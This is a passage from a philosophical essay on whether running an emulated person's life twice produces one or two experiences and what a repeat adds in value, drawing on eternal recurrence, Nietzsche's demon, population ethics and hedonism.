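Ian Hacking replied to Black in 1975 that the same universe could be described as containing one sphere in a tightly curved space, where a traveler who leaves the sphere in a straight line soon arrives back at it. Anything we say about the two spheres can be restated in terms of one sphere and the journey around the space. The reply also applies to the flashes, which could be one flash on a small circle of time. This weakens Black's example, since we think there are two spheres partly because we were told so at the start. But it doesn't prove the principle, because two spheres in flat space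 and one sphere in curved space look like different possibilities, and only someone who already accepts premise 4 has to treat them as the same.

One can also reject premise 2. In *The Stoic Cosmos* (2025), Ricardo Salles argues that the Stoics distinguished a type of event from its individual instances, as we distinguish a word from its appearances on a page. Two battles of Austerlitz can be the same type of battle and still be two battles if they occur at different times. On his account, times are distinct as a basic fact about the world, whatever happens in them, so an endless series of matching cycles is consistent. This will not persuade anyone who shares Barnes's view that time is nothing more than change, and choosing between those views of time is no easier than solving the original problem.

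Schapiro tries to keep both premises 2 and 4. In Stoic physics, god survives the fire and goes on thinking. Schapiro proposes that god recognizes each transition from one world to the next, and that these acts of recognition put the worlds in order. He presents this as an addition to what the Stoics wrote. He anticipates the objection that the acts of recognition would be as indiscernible as the worlds, and answers that they have the same content but are distinct acts, because each one constitutes a different transition.

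But if two acts of recognition can be exactly alike and still be two, it's unclear why two worlds couldn't be as well, even without a god. The proposal would work better if god remembered the earlier cycles and so recognized the tenth as the tenth. But then god's state of mind would differ from cycle to cycle, so not everything would repeat.

### Nietzsche's demon

In section 341 of *The Gay Science* (1882), Friedrich Nietzsche asks you to imagine that a demon comes to you at your loneliest and says you will have to live your life again innumerable times, with every pain and joy in the same order, down to the spider and the moonlight between the trees. He asks whether you would gnash your teeth and curse the demon or tell him that you had never heard anything more divine. Nietzsche calls the thought "the greatest weight" and imagines it lying on every action.

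It isn't obvious why eternal recurrence should matter to us. Ivan Soll, the philosopher most closely associated with this complaint, made it in a 1973 essay, and Arnold Zuboff wrote about the problem the same year. A person who dreads tomorrow's operation expects to wake up tomorrow with today's memories, but nobody in the next cycle will remember this one. Nor can we look forward to the next cycle as we do to tomorrow, because we would reach it only through a new infancy. The pains don't add up for anyone either, since nobody carries the weariness of one cycle into the next. So indifference would be the sensible response to the demon.

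The demon also says that *you* will live again, which may be false. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, notes that philosophers mostly deny that an exact duplicate of you on a distant planet would be you. He thinks the same about a duplicate in the distant future, especially if it arose by chance rather than because of anything you did. If he is right, the future lives the demon describes would belong to other people who resemble you.

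One could reply on Nietzsche's behalf that memory matters less than the argument requires. Most people would be terrified of surgery without anesthetic even if they knew a drug would afterward erase all memory of it. This shows that a pain can be worth dreading even if nobody will remember it, but it doesn't show that the same is true of pain in the next cycle. The patient goes into the operating room with her memories, and her fear of the pain is continuous with the pain. The next cycle has no such connection to this one.

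Recurrence would also take away the familiar comfort that a bad hour, once over, is over for good. Augustine made a related point against cyclical theories. He argued that a soul which must return to misery can't be truly happy, because either it knows what is coming and is afraid, or it doesn't know and its happiness rests on a mistake. This argument has some force against anyone who takes comfort in pain being past. A defender of indifference to recurrence will say that the person in this cycle is still finished with the pain, and that the comfort only ever concerned that person.

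A different reply is that the demon's question can test someone's attitude to life even if no future cycle concerns them. For example, a woman who says she would marry the same man again is telling us about the marriage she had, even though nobody is offering her another and she wouldn't remember the first one in it. Martin Heidegger observed that Nietzsche first presents recurrence as a question rather than a fact, and many readers have taken the passage as a test of this kind.

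This seems the best way to read the passage, but it means the passage is little help in deciding whether a repeated life adds anything. Someone could say yes to the demon with delight and still believe that a second cycle would be worthless. The indifference argument also shows, at most, that the person living now has no selfish reason to care about the next cycle. If that cycle is a real second occurrence, anyone who has a toothache in it will still be in pain.

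The demon's message is part of what repeats, since he includes "this moment and I myself" among the things that will return. So whatever you answer, your counterpart in every other cycle gives the same answer, and you can't use the message to do better next time.

### A simulation has a world outside it

A re-executed simulation resembles a recurring cosmos only from the inside. The emulated Alice cannot tell from anything in her life whether the year outside is 2030 or 2130. But the world outside the simulation does not repeat with it. By 2130, the people who started the original run are dead, and there are electricity bills and logged start times for both runs.

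The argument for a single cycle does not apply to the two runs. The identity of indiscernibles applies only to things that match in every quality and relation, and the runs have different relations to everything around them because one comes a hundred years before the other. Schwitzgebel sets aside worries about indiscernible cycles by imagining that each repeat of the cosmos carries a unique tag. Re-executions don't need a tag because their dates already distinguish them.

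The principle is false for ordinary objects if it is restricted to how things are in themselves, ignoring their surroundings. Two coins fresh from the same mint could be exactly alike in themselves and still be two coins. Using the restricted principle to count two runs that match step for step as one run therefore requires an argument that runs are special.

The ancient argument therefore does not support Unification, the view that both runs give rise to one experience. A recurring cosmos might contain only one of each experience because it contains only one of each event, but the run in the machine room in 2130 is plainly a second event. A supporter of Unification has to claim that experiences, unlike coins or runs, cannot differ only in when and where they occur. Zuboff claims this, but he bases it on a comparison between experiences and novels.

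### Why a closed program must repeat

In his notebooks, Nietzsche tried to prove that recurrence really happens. He reasoned that the universe lasts for ever but contains a finite amount of energy, so it can pass through only finitely many arrangements and must eventually repeat them. The sociologist Georg Simmel found a counterexample. Three wheels of equal size turn on one axle, each with a mark on its rim, and the marks start lined up. The second wheel turns twice as fast as the first, and the third at 1/π of the first wheel's speed. The first two marks line up only when the first wheel has made a whole number of turns, n. The third wheel has then made n/π turns, which is never a whole number because π is not a ratio of whole numbers, so the three marks never line up again.

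Nietzsche's argument fails for the wheels because a wheel can stop at infinitely many angles. A digital memory is different, since each bit has only two settings. Consider a program with b bits of memory that is deterministic and *closed*, meaning that it receives no input after it starts. The b bits hold its complete state, including its place in its own instructions and the workings of any random-number generator. If the program never halts, it must eventually repeat itself for ever:

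1. Each bit is 0 or 1, so the memory has at most 2^b possible states.
2. Call the states that the program passes through S0, S1, S2 and so on. After 2^b steps, the list has 2^b + 1 entries, which is more than the number of possible states. So some state appears twice: Si = Sj, with i earlier than j.
3. The update rule F gives the same result from the same state, so S(i+1) = F(Si) = F(Sj) = S(j+1). By the same reasoning S(i+2) = S(j+2), and so on without end.
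4. So from step i onward, the program goes through the same j − i steps again and again.

With 3 bits there are 8 possible states, and a repeat must occur by step 8. Take the following rule: drop the leftmost digit, move the other two one place to the left, and write the opposite of the old middle digit on the right. Starting from 000, the program goes:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
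|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 000 | 001 | 011 | 110 | 100 | 001 | 011 | 110 | 100 |

The state at step 5 is the same as the state at step 1, so the program cycles through 001, 011, 110 and 100 forever and never returns to its starting state, 000. The proof guarantees a loop, but not one that includes the starting state.

The program's memory doesn't record how many laps it has made. State 001 has the same three digits whether the program reached it from 000 or from 100. Adding a lap counter would only postpone the repeat. The counter's digits would be part of the state, so the laps would differ for a while, but a counter with finitely many digits eventually runs out of new numbers. The proof applies to the enlarged program whatever the counter does then.

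The guarantee sets only an upper limit on how long the repeat will take, and that limit can be very long. A program with 64 bits of memory, taking a billion steps a second, could run for about 585 years before it had to revisit a state. An emulated brain would need vastly more memory, so the limit for a closed simulation of someone's life would be far longer than the age of the universe. Many programs loop much sooner, as the 3-bit one does, but the proof doesn't show which ones.

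If such a program were conscious, each lap after the first would be a re-execution, even though nobody ordered it or reloaded a checkpoint. The last state of one lap simply produces the first state of the next. A diagram of the four states and the arrows between them is a closed circle, with no separate laps to count. A machine running the program has a tenth lap and an eleventh because time passes in the room around it. If the program were the whole of reality, whether there was an eleventh lap would again depend on whether time can pass when nothing differs.

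## How much a repeat is worth

If Duplication is right, the run in 2130 contains a second experience exactly like the one in 2030. The second experience might still be worth less than the first. Repeating a happy life could add as much good as the first run did, only a little, or none, or it could even make the first run less valuable.

### Four valuations

Schwitzgebel sets out these options for whole universes. In the world he calls Once and Done, there is a Big Bang, a long history and a Big Crunch, and then nothing. In Twice and Done, the same history happens once more before everything ends. In Repetitive Erasure it happens again and again forever, and each crunch wipes out every trace of what came before. If a single run has value v, there are four simple ways to value n runs:

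- *Linear Value*: every run adds v, so n runs are worth nv and Repetitive Erasure is infinitely good.
- *Equal Value*: n runs are worth v, however large n is.
- *Diminishing Returns*: a second run adds something, but less than v. For example, each run might add a fixed fraction r of what the run before it added, which gives a total of v + vr + vr² + …, or v(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).
- *Loss of Value*: two runs are worth less than one. For example, each repetition might carry a cost p that is greater than v, which gives a total of nv − p(n − 1).

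The last two formulas are only illustrations, and many others would fit the descriptions. For a good life with v = 100, r = 0.5 and p = 150, the totals are:

| | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs | 10 runs | Endless runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Value | 100 | 200 | 300 | 1,000 | infinitely good |
| Equal Value | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Diminishing Returns | 100 | 150 | 175 | 199.8 | 200 |
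| Loss of Value | 100 | 50 | 0 | −350 | infinitely bad |

For a life so bad that v = −100, with r and p unchanged, they are:

| | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs | 10 runs | Endless runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Value | −100 | −200 | −300 | −1,000 | infinitely bad |
| Equal Value | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Diminishing Returns | −100 | −150 | −175 | −199.8 | −200 |
| Loss of Value | −100 | −350 | −600 | −2,350 | infinitely bad |

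With these numbers for Diminishing Returns, infinitely many repeats together add no more than one extra life would. The tenth run of the bad life is as painful as the first, but it adds only about 0.2 units of badness, compared with 100 for the first.

Loss of Value is hard to apply to bad lives. The table treats repetition as bad in itself, in addition to the suffering. But people who find Loss of Value attractive usually think that repeating something makes it matter less. If repetition made suffering matter less in the same way, two runs of an agony would together be less bad than one, and a torturer could improve the world by running the victim again, which nobody should accept.

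### Futility and inferiority

Kent's replication futility is Equal Value applied to Alice. His replication inferiority, the view that N runs of Alice are worth less than N different lives, neither implies Diminishing Returns nor follows from it, though the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose every run of Alice adds 100, and a set of lives earns a bonus of 10 for each kind of life beyond the first. Three runs of Alice are worth 300, and one run each of Alice, Bob and Carol is worth 320. Replication inferiority is true because the repeats are worth less than the different lives, even though Alice's third run adds as much as her first. Suppose instead that the value of a world levels off as good lives accumulate, whether or not they are alike. Three runs of Alice and one run each of Alice, Bob and Carol might then both be worth 175. Each extra life adds less than the one before, but replication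 inferiority is false because the repeats are worth as much as the different lives.

Kent also prefers the different lives for a reason he calls cosmic justice. Even if every run benefits Alice fully, it seems unfair to give her N lives and everyone else none. This objection doesn't apply if Alice's checkpoint is the only one left in 2130, because no one else could use the computer time. A variety bonus isn't a reason to leave the machine idle either.

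Much of the evidence against repetition compares identical lives with different ones. Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that a billion identical Alices are less interesting, and less good to have created, than a billion different people. *Population ethics and the value of variety*, an online post, compares ten equally happy people who are all alike with ten who are all different. Anyone who prefers the varied group has a reason to accept replication inferiority, but could still think a second Alice is worth as much as the first.

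A more relevant example in the same post is that it is hard to care much more about a hundred identical copies of our universe than about one. But people also find it hard to care a hundred times as much about a hundred different disasters as about one, so the reaction may only show that our feelings don't grow in proportion to the numbers involved.

The usual explanation of diminishing returns doesn't help either. We value an eleventh orange less than the first because by then we are tired of oranges. Kent points out that nobody can tire of Alices in this way, since no outsider meets them and no Alice remembers an earlier run. His thought experiment therefore also has no observer who could find a billion Alices less interesting.

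### The goldfish argument

Schwitzgebel argues against Equal Value and Loss of Value with a story about a goldfish that remembers only the last thirty seconds, as people wrongly believe real goldfish do. It swims around a ring-shaped pool every two minutes. Each time, it passes the same reeds and stones and greets the same oncoming fish as a stranger. Every circuit is identical, including what the goldfish thinks and feels, and the goldfish is happy.

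Someone now stops the fish and explains that it has done all this before. Schwitzgebel says that it would want to carry on anyway, and rightly so. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Each circuit is good for the fish, however many circuits came before.
2. So it is better to let the fish swim on than to stop it.
3. Repeats of a whole history are like circuits of the pool.
4. So another repeat makes things better, and Equal Value and Loss of Value are false.

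Premise 1 is plausible because the fish is in the same state on its millionth circuit as on its first, so if it enjoyed the first, it enjoys the millionth too. However, the philosopher Ben Bramble doubts that more of the same pleasure keeps making a life better.

The step to 2 is appealing partly because the fish is disappointed. If someone stopped the fish painlessly in its sleep, without explaining anything, many people would still think it had lost something. But they might be thinking of what the fish is owed rather than how much good the world contains. A defender of Equal Value can agree that stopping the fish wrongs it and still deny that another circuit improves the world.

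Premise 3 is the least secure. The fish resembles the looping program of the previous section, which passes from one lap to the next without anyone reloading it. A re-execution is different, because the run of 2030 is over by 2130 and only a file remains. Leaving that file unloaded doesn't interrupt anyone's experience. A closer comparison would be a fish that dies at the end of its circuit, after which someone decides whether to hatch an identical fish to swim the circuit again. Deciding not to would disappoint neither fish, since the first would be dead and the second would never exist.

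This difference is real, but it doesn't show that the second run is worthless. If someone wrote the program from scratch, no dying patient was hoping for it to run, so nobody was waiting for the first run either. If that run still made the world better, the second can't be worthless just because nobody is waiting for it. Someone who thinks that creating happy beings never improves the world can deny that either run does, but that has nothing to do with repetition.

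The fish example therefore gives some reason to doubt Equal Value. Whatever was good about the first circuit is also present in the next, so a defender has to explain why the next one adds no value. Kent describes the natural answer, which is that once Alice's life has been written into the universe, writing it in again adds nothing. The fish example doesn't refute this answer, because it only shows what is good for the fish, and the dispute is about whether another instance of that good makes the world better.

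The comparison with the fish is much closer once a second run is under way. At forty, the Alice of that run has plans for tomorrow, and switching her off would be like stopping the fish halfway around. One can consistently think that there was no reason to start her run but that there is now a strong reason not to stop it. If Equal Value is true, though, that reason must lie in what Alice would lose, since the world's total value would be the same either way.

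### Can shrinking returns add up to infinity?

Schwitzgebel allows that later repeats might take something away from the first, and he does not insist on Linear Value. He concludes that Diminishing Returns is right as long as stopping the fish does more harm than letting it continue and so make its earlier circuits less rare. He adds that Repetitive Erasure would still be infinitely valuable if the value each repeat adds does not keep shrinking towards zero.

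That condition is sufficient for the total to grow without limit, but it isn't necessary. If every repeat adds at least 1 unit, a million repeats add at least a million units. But the total can also grow without limit when the amount added shrinks towards zero. Suppose the nth run adds 100/n units, so the runs add 100, 50, 33.3, 25 and so on. Runs 3 and 4 each add at least 25, so together they add more than 50. Runs 5 to 8 each add at least 12.5, so they also add more than 50 together, as do runs 9 to 16. Every doubling of the number of runs adds at least another 50, so the total eventually passes any number.

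The total grows very slowly. It passes 1,000, the value of ten first runs, at run 12,367, and takes about 272 million runs to pass 2,000. If each run instead adds half as much as the one before, the total never passes 200. In both patterns the value added by each run shrinks towards zero, so whether the total is infinite depends on how fast that value shrinks.

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) is a draft theory of the value of populations that the philosopher William MacAskill developed with Christian Tarsney. Under this theory, each additional near-identical life or experience adds less value, and their total value can't exceed a fixed ceiling. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter asked why there should be a ceiling, since a logarithm also has diminishing returns but grows forever. The v/n total behaves much like a logarithm. Without a ceiling, enough runs of one barely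 pleasant life would outweigh a civilization of varied and wonderful ones. If that life is worth 1 and the civilization 1,000, this would take about 10⁴³⁴ runs under the v/n rule.

Someone deciding whether to do one more run can compare the good it would add with the good its resources could do elsewhere, without knowing the total for infinitely many runs. If the first run is worth 100 units and the resources for each run could do 1 unit of good elsewhere, halving the value with each repeat makes the seventh run worthwhile (it adds about 1.6 units) but not the eighth (about 0.8). If the nth run instead adds v/n, where v is the value of the first, every run before the hundredth is worthwhile and the hundredth breaks even.

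### Uniqueness

Schwitzgebel notes that one Mona Lisa is extremely valuable, but if there were a billion of them, none would be worth much. He suspects that this judgment reflects market thinking, valuing things by what we would pay for them when they are scarce. Prices are a poor guide here, since nobody is buying or selling Alice's life. Still, some philosophers think uniqueness makes things more valuable for their own sake.

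Bradford's *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons* examines the idea that being unique can make something more valuable. Defenders of this idea say that uniqueness can only enhance value that is already there. A toothbrush curled like a corkscrew by a factory fault is unique, but that gives it no value for its own sake.

Suppose Alice's life is worth 100, plus a bonus of 30 if it is the only one of its kind. One run is then worth 130. Two runs are worth 200, because neither is unique, so the second adds only 70. A third run adds the full 100, because the bonus is already gone. Valuing strict uniqueness therefore reduces what the second run adds, but not what later runs add. If the bonus were more than 100, the second run would make things worse, but every later run would still make them better. For each run to add less than the one before, we would need to value rarity, which fades gradually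 as copies accumulate.

Human lives may also lack the kind of uniqueness that adds value. Bradford notes that every snowflake is said to be unique, yet we don't value snowflakes for that. A stamp that collectors prize for a printing error stands out from a large run of identical stamps, whereas snowflakes have no standard pattern to stand out from. Human lives seem more like snowflakes in this respect. If so, Alice's life never had extra value from being unique, so the second run can't reduce that value.

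Bradford's main objection is that if uniqueness made things better, we would have some reason to make things unique. About 650 Stradivarius violins survive, and destroying all but one would make the last one unique. She finds it absurd that this would count even slightly in favor of destroying the others. If we reply that the reason exists but is too weak to notice, it becomes hard to explain why the last surviving Stradivarius would deserve so much more protection than any of the 650 does now.

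The objection is weaker against someone who only declines to run a program again, because declining to make a second violin is not the same as destroying one. And no one could make a later run unique by destroying the earlier one, because the earlier run has already happened.

Bradford's alternative, in *Irreplaceable Value* (2024), is that some things are irreplaceable because their value depends on good-making features that nothing else could have. This gives us reasons to preserve and protect them. A later run of Alice copies everything about how her life went, but it can't be the life that ran in 2030. If that historical fact matters, it gives us a reason to look after the original while it is running, but no reason to think that a later run lacks value or makes the earlier one less valuable.

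In *The Value of a Life*, McGinn defends the opposite conclusion. He argues that if a million exact duplicates of you lived around the universe, your life would be worth less, because you would contribute nothing that others couldn't. He compares two bird species that evolved separately until they were indistinguishable, and thinks it would be less bad to lose one of them than to lose a species with no double. These cases are mostly about whether something can take the place of what is lost. If one bird species dies out, the other remains, but in a series of isolated runs, each Alice is gone before the next begins, and none of them contributed anything to the outside world.

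### Variety

Variety is a better reason than uniqueness to prefer different lives to repeats. Lemos (2010) argues in *Summation, Variety, and Indeterminate Value* that the importance of variety is a serious problem for theories that simply add up the values of things.

Forethought compares two imagined worlds of equal size. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives that are all different. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Homogeneity has more total happiness and is perfectly equal, so standard theories rank it higher, yet it seems impoverished. Forethought draws an analogy to art and exploration, where making the first *David* or being the first to reach the South Pole seems worth more than doing the same thing for the thousandth time.

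The South Pole example doesn't apply neatly to re-execution. If the emulated Alice is the first person in her simulated world to reach its South Pole, she is the first there in every run, unlike a tourist who arrives after someone else.

Forethought models the value of variety by picturing the possible kinds of experience as points on a color wheel. Each good experience sends current to its own point and to those nearby. More current makes a point brighter, but each addition brightens it less. In a toy version, brightness is x/(x + 1), where x is the current at a point. If one run supplies x = 1, the brightness is 0.5. A second run raises it to 0.667, so it adds a third as much as the first. But if each run supplies only x = 0.000001, the second adds 99.9998% as much as the first. On this theory, a universe full of copies can therefore be a bad outcome even though one repeat has almost full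 value.

MacAskill intends the Saturation View to work this way, and writes in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* that two identical blissful lives are a lot better than one. So even someone strongly moved by the dullness of Homogeneity could think that running Alice again in 2130 would be nearly as good as running her in 2030.

Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's life better. Suppose the choice in 2130 is between a second run of Alice worth 100 and a new person, Bob, whose life would be worth 95. Choosing Bob for the sake of variety gives up 5 units of well-being, and Bob doesn't benefit from being different. MacAskill replies that his claim about variety was always about the overall pattern of lives, and that anyone who values art or wilderness for its own sake must also sometimes prefer worlds that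 are worse for the people in them. This is a fair reply, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that only the well-being of individuals matters.

Anyone who values variety also needs a way to measure how alike two lives are. Kent imagines a glitch that briefly gives one patch of Alice's visual field a slightly different shade. The glitch can hardly change what her life is worth, so if an exact repeat adds nothing, a nearly exact one should add next to nothing. If repeats are worthless because of Unification, however, the altered shade makes a new experience, which counts in full. The best future might then consist of an enormous number of lives that differ only trivially, which is not what people who value variety want.

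If similarity lowers the value of a life, it is hard to confine the effect to emulations. Kent asks whether one worker ant's life differs significantly from another's, and asks the same about cows and sheep. He also shows that if the space of possible lives is *compact* (limited in a certain mathematical sense), then for any degree of similarity short of identity, a large enough population must contain two people whose lives are at least that similar. He suggests that, for practical purposes, any sensible measure of the difference between lives would treat existing human lives as infinitely far apart, and warns that arguing otherwise could become a coded way of dehumanizing people.

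Linear Value avoids these problems because it needs no measure of similarity. Its drawback is that, as Kent says, an artificial intelligence told to maximize the number of emulated human lives would look for the life that is easiest to emulate and run it everywhere.

### Does it matter what happened long ago?

Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. A well-known objection is that whether it would be good to have a child then depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems irrelevant. If their lives were wonderful, a pleasant new life might lower the average and so make the outcome worse.

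Every alternative to Linear Value faces a version of this objection. Suppose an archivist in 2130 can run either Alice, whose first run would be worth 100, or Bob, who has never run and would be worth 60. With r = 0.5, Alice is the better choice if she has never run before. If she ran once in 2030, a repeat is worth only 50, and the archivist should choose Bob. The right choice therefore depends on a fact about the distant past that makes no difference to how either life would feel, and if the logs are missing, the archivist may not be able to tell which choice is right.

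If Equal Value is true, what a run adds also depends on future runs. If Alice is certain to run in 2130, running her in 2030 adds nothing, and given that she ran in 2030, the run in 2130 adds nothing either. But if both operators cancel for that reason, the world loses 100. Unification faced the same problem with the two pinpricks a million years apart, and Equal Value faces it even though there are two experiences here.

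Forethought accepts that its theory depends on history, but replies that valuing variety means caring how things relate to one another, so some dependence is unavoidable. It also argues that the dependence is narrow. Average utilitarianism makes every past life relevant, whereas on the Saturation View the ancient Egyptians matter only if their experiences were similar to the ones we might create. If each extra copy also adds nearly the same value until there are huge numbers of copies, a few earlier runs make almost no difference.

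Forethought also asks us to imagine that perfect replicas of an Egyptian society have already existed trillions of times. It suggests that it would then seem quite natural to treat this as relevant and create some new form of life instead. That reaction does seem natural, but the example compares a repeat with something new, so a bonus for variety would explain it without making each repeat worth less than the last. Such a bonus also depends on history, because Alice's first run gets it in a world that already contains other people and her second doesn't. But every repeat still has the full value of the life and lacks only the bonus.

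The dependence is more troubling if the universe is infinite. One of MacAskill's readers points out that every possible kind of experience might then already exist infinitely many times. If value has a ceiling, total value would already be at that ceiling, and no further life, new or repeated, could add to it. Bostrom raised much the same problem for Unification.

Forethought admits that we may well live in such a universe. It leans towards a version of the theory that uses a number system with infinitely small quantities, so that one more copy adds an infinitesimal amount of value. The added life then only breaks ties between worlds whose ordinary values are equal, which seems too little for a whole happy life. We could instead count only the runs made by our own civilization, but then we would need a reason to ignore matching lives elsewhere.

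### Wei Dai's hundred copies

In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, the computer engineer Wei Dai describes a choice that separates Linear Value from its rivals. A being called Omega appears and tells you that you and all other humans live in a simulation. There are 100 identical copies of it across the universe, all in step with one another but not communicating. The organization that runs the servers has almost no money left and has two options:

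- A: shut down 99 copies and keep the remaining one running until the universe ends.
- B: bet the remaining money at fair odds of 99 to 1. If the organization wins, all 100 copies keep running. If it loses, it has to shut them all down.

In Wei Dai's thought experiment, an organization running 100 identical copies of the simulation you live in can either keep one copy for certain or take a 1% chance of keeping all 100. The organization is utilitarian and is indifferent, because both options have the same expected number of copies. Omega, a hypothetical superintelligence, lets you choose instead. Wei Dai prefers to keep one copy for certain and guesses that most people would too. He explains that extra identical copies of him add little value, so losing some of them matters little as long as one survives. He presents this as an intuition that he doesn't know how to fit into an ethical theory.

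People may choose A for other reasons. One commenter says some people dislike gambling. Another replies that we avoid gambling with money because our first $100 is worth more to us than our last, so an aversion to gambling with copies would need a similar explanation. A third points out that your own copy has a 1% chance of surviving under either option, but A guarantees that some copy survives. Anyone who accepts Unification will choose A because they think there is only one set of experiences to save.

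A further comment supposes that someone else is certain to keep another 50 copies running. The commenter then finds it more reasonable to be indifferent between A and B, but still thinks both are better than switching off all 100 copies and spending the money on a good time. If that is right, Equal Value is false, because it implies that the 100 copies add nothing when another 50 will run anyway.

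The same choice can be posed for runs in series. A machine is due to run the same simulation 100 times, one after another, but the funding falls short before the first run. The operators can pay for one complete run or take a 1% chance of paying for all 100. The operators must choose, because telling the people inside which run they are in would make the runs different. Choosing the single run also destroys nobody, whereas option A in Wei Dai's version destroys 99 inhabited worlds.

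The table shows the expected value of each option, using the earlier numbers. The last two columns give the value added if the operators face the same kind of choice after one run has finished.

| | One run for certain | 1% chance of 100 runs | One more run for certain | 1% chance of 100 more runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Value | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal Value | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Diminishing Returns | 100 | 2 | 50 | 1 |
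| Loss of Value | 100 | −48.5 | −50 | −50 |

Before the simulation has first run, every view except Linear Value favors the certain run. Afterward, only Diminishing Returns does, so Equal Value can't explain why someone would still prefer the certain run.

The choice could still be ordinary caution. We can test this by offering the same person the same odds on 100 different lives. If they again choose a single certain run, their original choice is not evidence that they value repeats any less.

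## Whether repetition is good for the person who lives it

A second run of a happy life could leave the world no better and still be good for the person living it. Replication futility, as Kent describes it, implies that a repeat adds nothing even for Alice, the simulated person, although she appreciates her life in every run. Someone who doubts the value of a repeat only because they care about variety could still think it is good for Alice. We need to know whose life the second run is before we can judge whether Alice gains anything from it.

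### Whose life is it?

Suppose each run takes Alice from the age of 21 to the age of 81, with one run starting in 2030 and the other in 2130. There are at least three ways to describe what happens:

- *One long life*: Alice lives for 60 years, is absent for 40, and then lives for 60 more, which repeat the first 60 exactly.
- *Separate lives*: the woman in 2130 is somebody new who is exactly like the woman in 2030, and each of them lives for 60 years.
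- *One life realized twice*: there is one Alice with one 60-year life, and both runs realize it, as two printings realize one novel.

| Account | What the run in 2130 is | Whom it could benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One long life | 60 more years for Alice | Alice, if repeated experiences can improve a life |
| Separate lives | A whole life for somebody new | The new person, if starting a life can benefit whoever lives it |
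| One life realized twice | The life Alice has anyway | Nobody, given that the run in 2030 took place |

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, discusses an idea from the philosopher Bernard Williams that is close to the last account. In the example, a machine makes many replicas of a woman called Mary Smith, and Williams suggests they are all instances of one "person-type". Loving the type would be like loving an opera. Someone who loves *Figaro* will go to a poor provincial performance rather than hear no *Figaro* at all.

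Parfit replies that a type is an abstract entity, like a number. It would survive the destruction of the universe, and it can't love anybody back. It's also hard to see how anything could be good or bad for it. So for one life realized twice to go well for someone, it has to be something concrete, such as a single stream of experience with two physical bases, which is what Unification claims.

The view that Alice has one long life has a different problem. Parfit argues that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, such as the way a person's later memories and intentions grow out of her earlier ones. The 81-year-old at the end of the first run has no such connection to the 21-year-old at the start of the second, who remembers none of those 60 years. Both runs continue the life of the dying woman whose brain was scanned, so they are more like two branches of her life than two consecutive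 parts of it. Someone might still think that Alice is the same person throughout for another reason, and then it matters whether a person can gain from having the same experiences again.

### Pleasures that are more of the same

Hedonism about well-being is the view that only pleasures and pains make a life go well or badly for the person living it. Most hedonists would count repeating the same pleasure as a further benefit. But Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, holds that "purely repeated" pleasures, those that bring nothing new in how they feel, add nothing in themselves to a person's lifetime well-being.

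Bramble's main reason is an example from the philosopher Fred Feldman. Porky spends all his time in a pigsty having sex with the pigs, which he greatly enjoys. He has no friends, knows nothing interesting, and never suffers from injury, loneliness or boredom. His life doesn't seem to go well compared with a normal human life, and making it longer doesn't seem to help. Bramble explains this partly by arguing that the pleasures of love, learning and art are more intense than they appear when we try to observe them. He also argues that Porky's pleasures soon stop offering anything new, whereas each friendship or great novel brings pleasures of its own.

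One objection is that a person like Mary can enjoy her morning coffee just as much every day. Bramble answers that many apparent repeats contain something new, such as a conversation with a friend. Even an exact repeat may refresh Mary or keep her going until something new comes along, and he thinks we mistake this usefulness for a direct contribution to her well-being.

Bramble thinks variety matters in its own right, and not only, as a critic might say, because it prevents boredom. He speculates that we lose interest in familiar things partly because we sense that they will give us fewer new pleasures.

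The example of Porky supports this view less than it seems to. Intuitively, no length of time in the pigsty adds up to a good human life, but that would also be true if every repeat added some value and the total approached a low limit. So we can accept this judgment about Porky and still think that the second cup of coffee makes Mary's life a little better.

### Timmerman and Pereira's dilemma

Timmerman and Pereira (2019), in *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False*, ask what happens when we apply the same idea to pain. Their dilemma runs as follows:

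1. If purely repeated pleasures add nothing to a life, then purely repeated pains either still make it worse or don't.
2. If they do, the theory treats pleasures and pains in deeply different ways and has deeply implausible implications about how to maximize well-being.
3. If they don't, a life of eternal pleasure can be just as good for someone as a life of eternal suffering.
4. None of this is credible, so the claim about repeated pleasures is false.

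We can see the trouble in step 2 by treating Alice's two runs as one long life. Suppose the pleasures in one run are worth 150 to her and the pains −50, so that one run is worth 100. If only the pains count again, two runs are worth 50, three are worth 0, and ten are worth −350, the same totals that Loss of Value gave for a good life. Repeating a wonderful life would be bad for her even if its only pains were a few toothaches. Similarly, in ordinary life, someone who had already felt every kind of pleasure open to her would gain nothing directly from another pleasant day, but any further pain would still be bad for her, so she would do best to spend the rest of her life in dreamless sleep.

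For step 3, imagine that Ruth and Simon will both live for ever. By forty they have felt the same kinds of pleasure and pain, to the same degrees. From then on Ruth has only familiar pleasures, while Simon has only familiar pains. According to Bramble, one person is better off than another in some respect only if she has felt a kind of pleasure that the other hasn't, or felt it more strongly, or has escaped a kind or degree of pain that the other felt. Neither Ruth nor Simon ever meets this condition, so on this view their lives are equally good.

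Timmerman and Pereira think Bramble can avoid the problem only by giving up his claim about repeated pleasures. But he would then lose what is distinctive about his hedonism and his answer to the objection that a large enough quantity of base pleasures would be better than a slightly smaller quantity of higher ones.

A compromise would be to count repeats for less, but not for nothing. If each repeat of a pleasure or pain counts half as much as the one before, an endless series is worth only twice its first instance. Eternal pleasure is then better than eternal suffering by at most four times the value of a first instance, which is absurdly little. If repeats lose their value more slowly, as in the v/n rule of the previous section, the gap between the two eternities can grow without limit. But the value of Porky's life can also grow without limit, so a long enough stay in the pigsty would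 be better than any ordinary life. It is hard to get the right answer about both Porky and Simon from a rule that treats pleasures and pains alike.

### Are repeated pains harmless?

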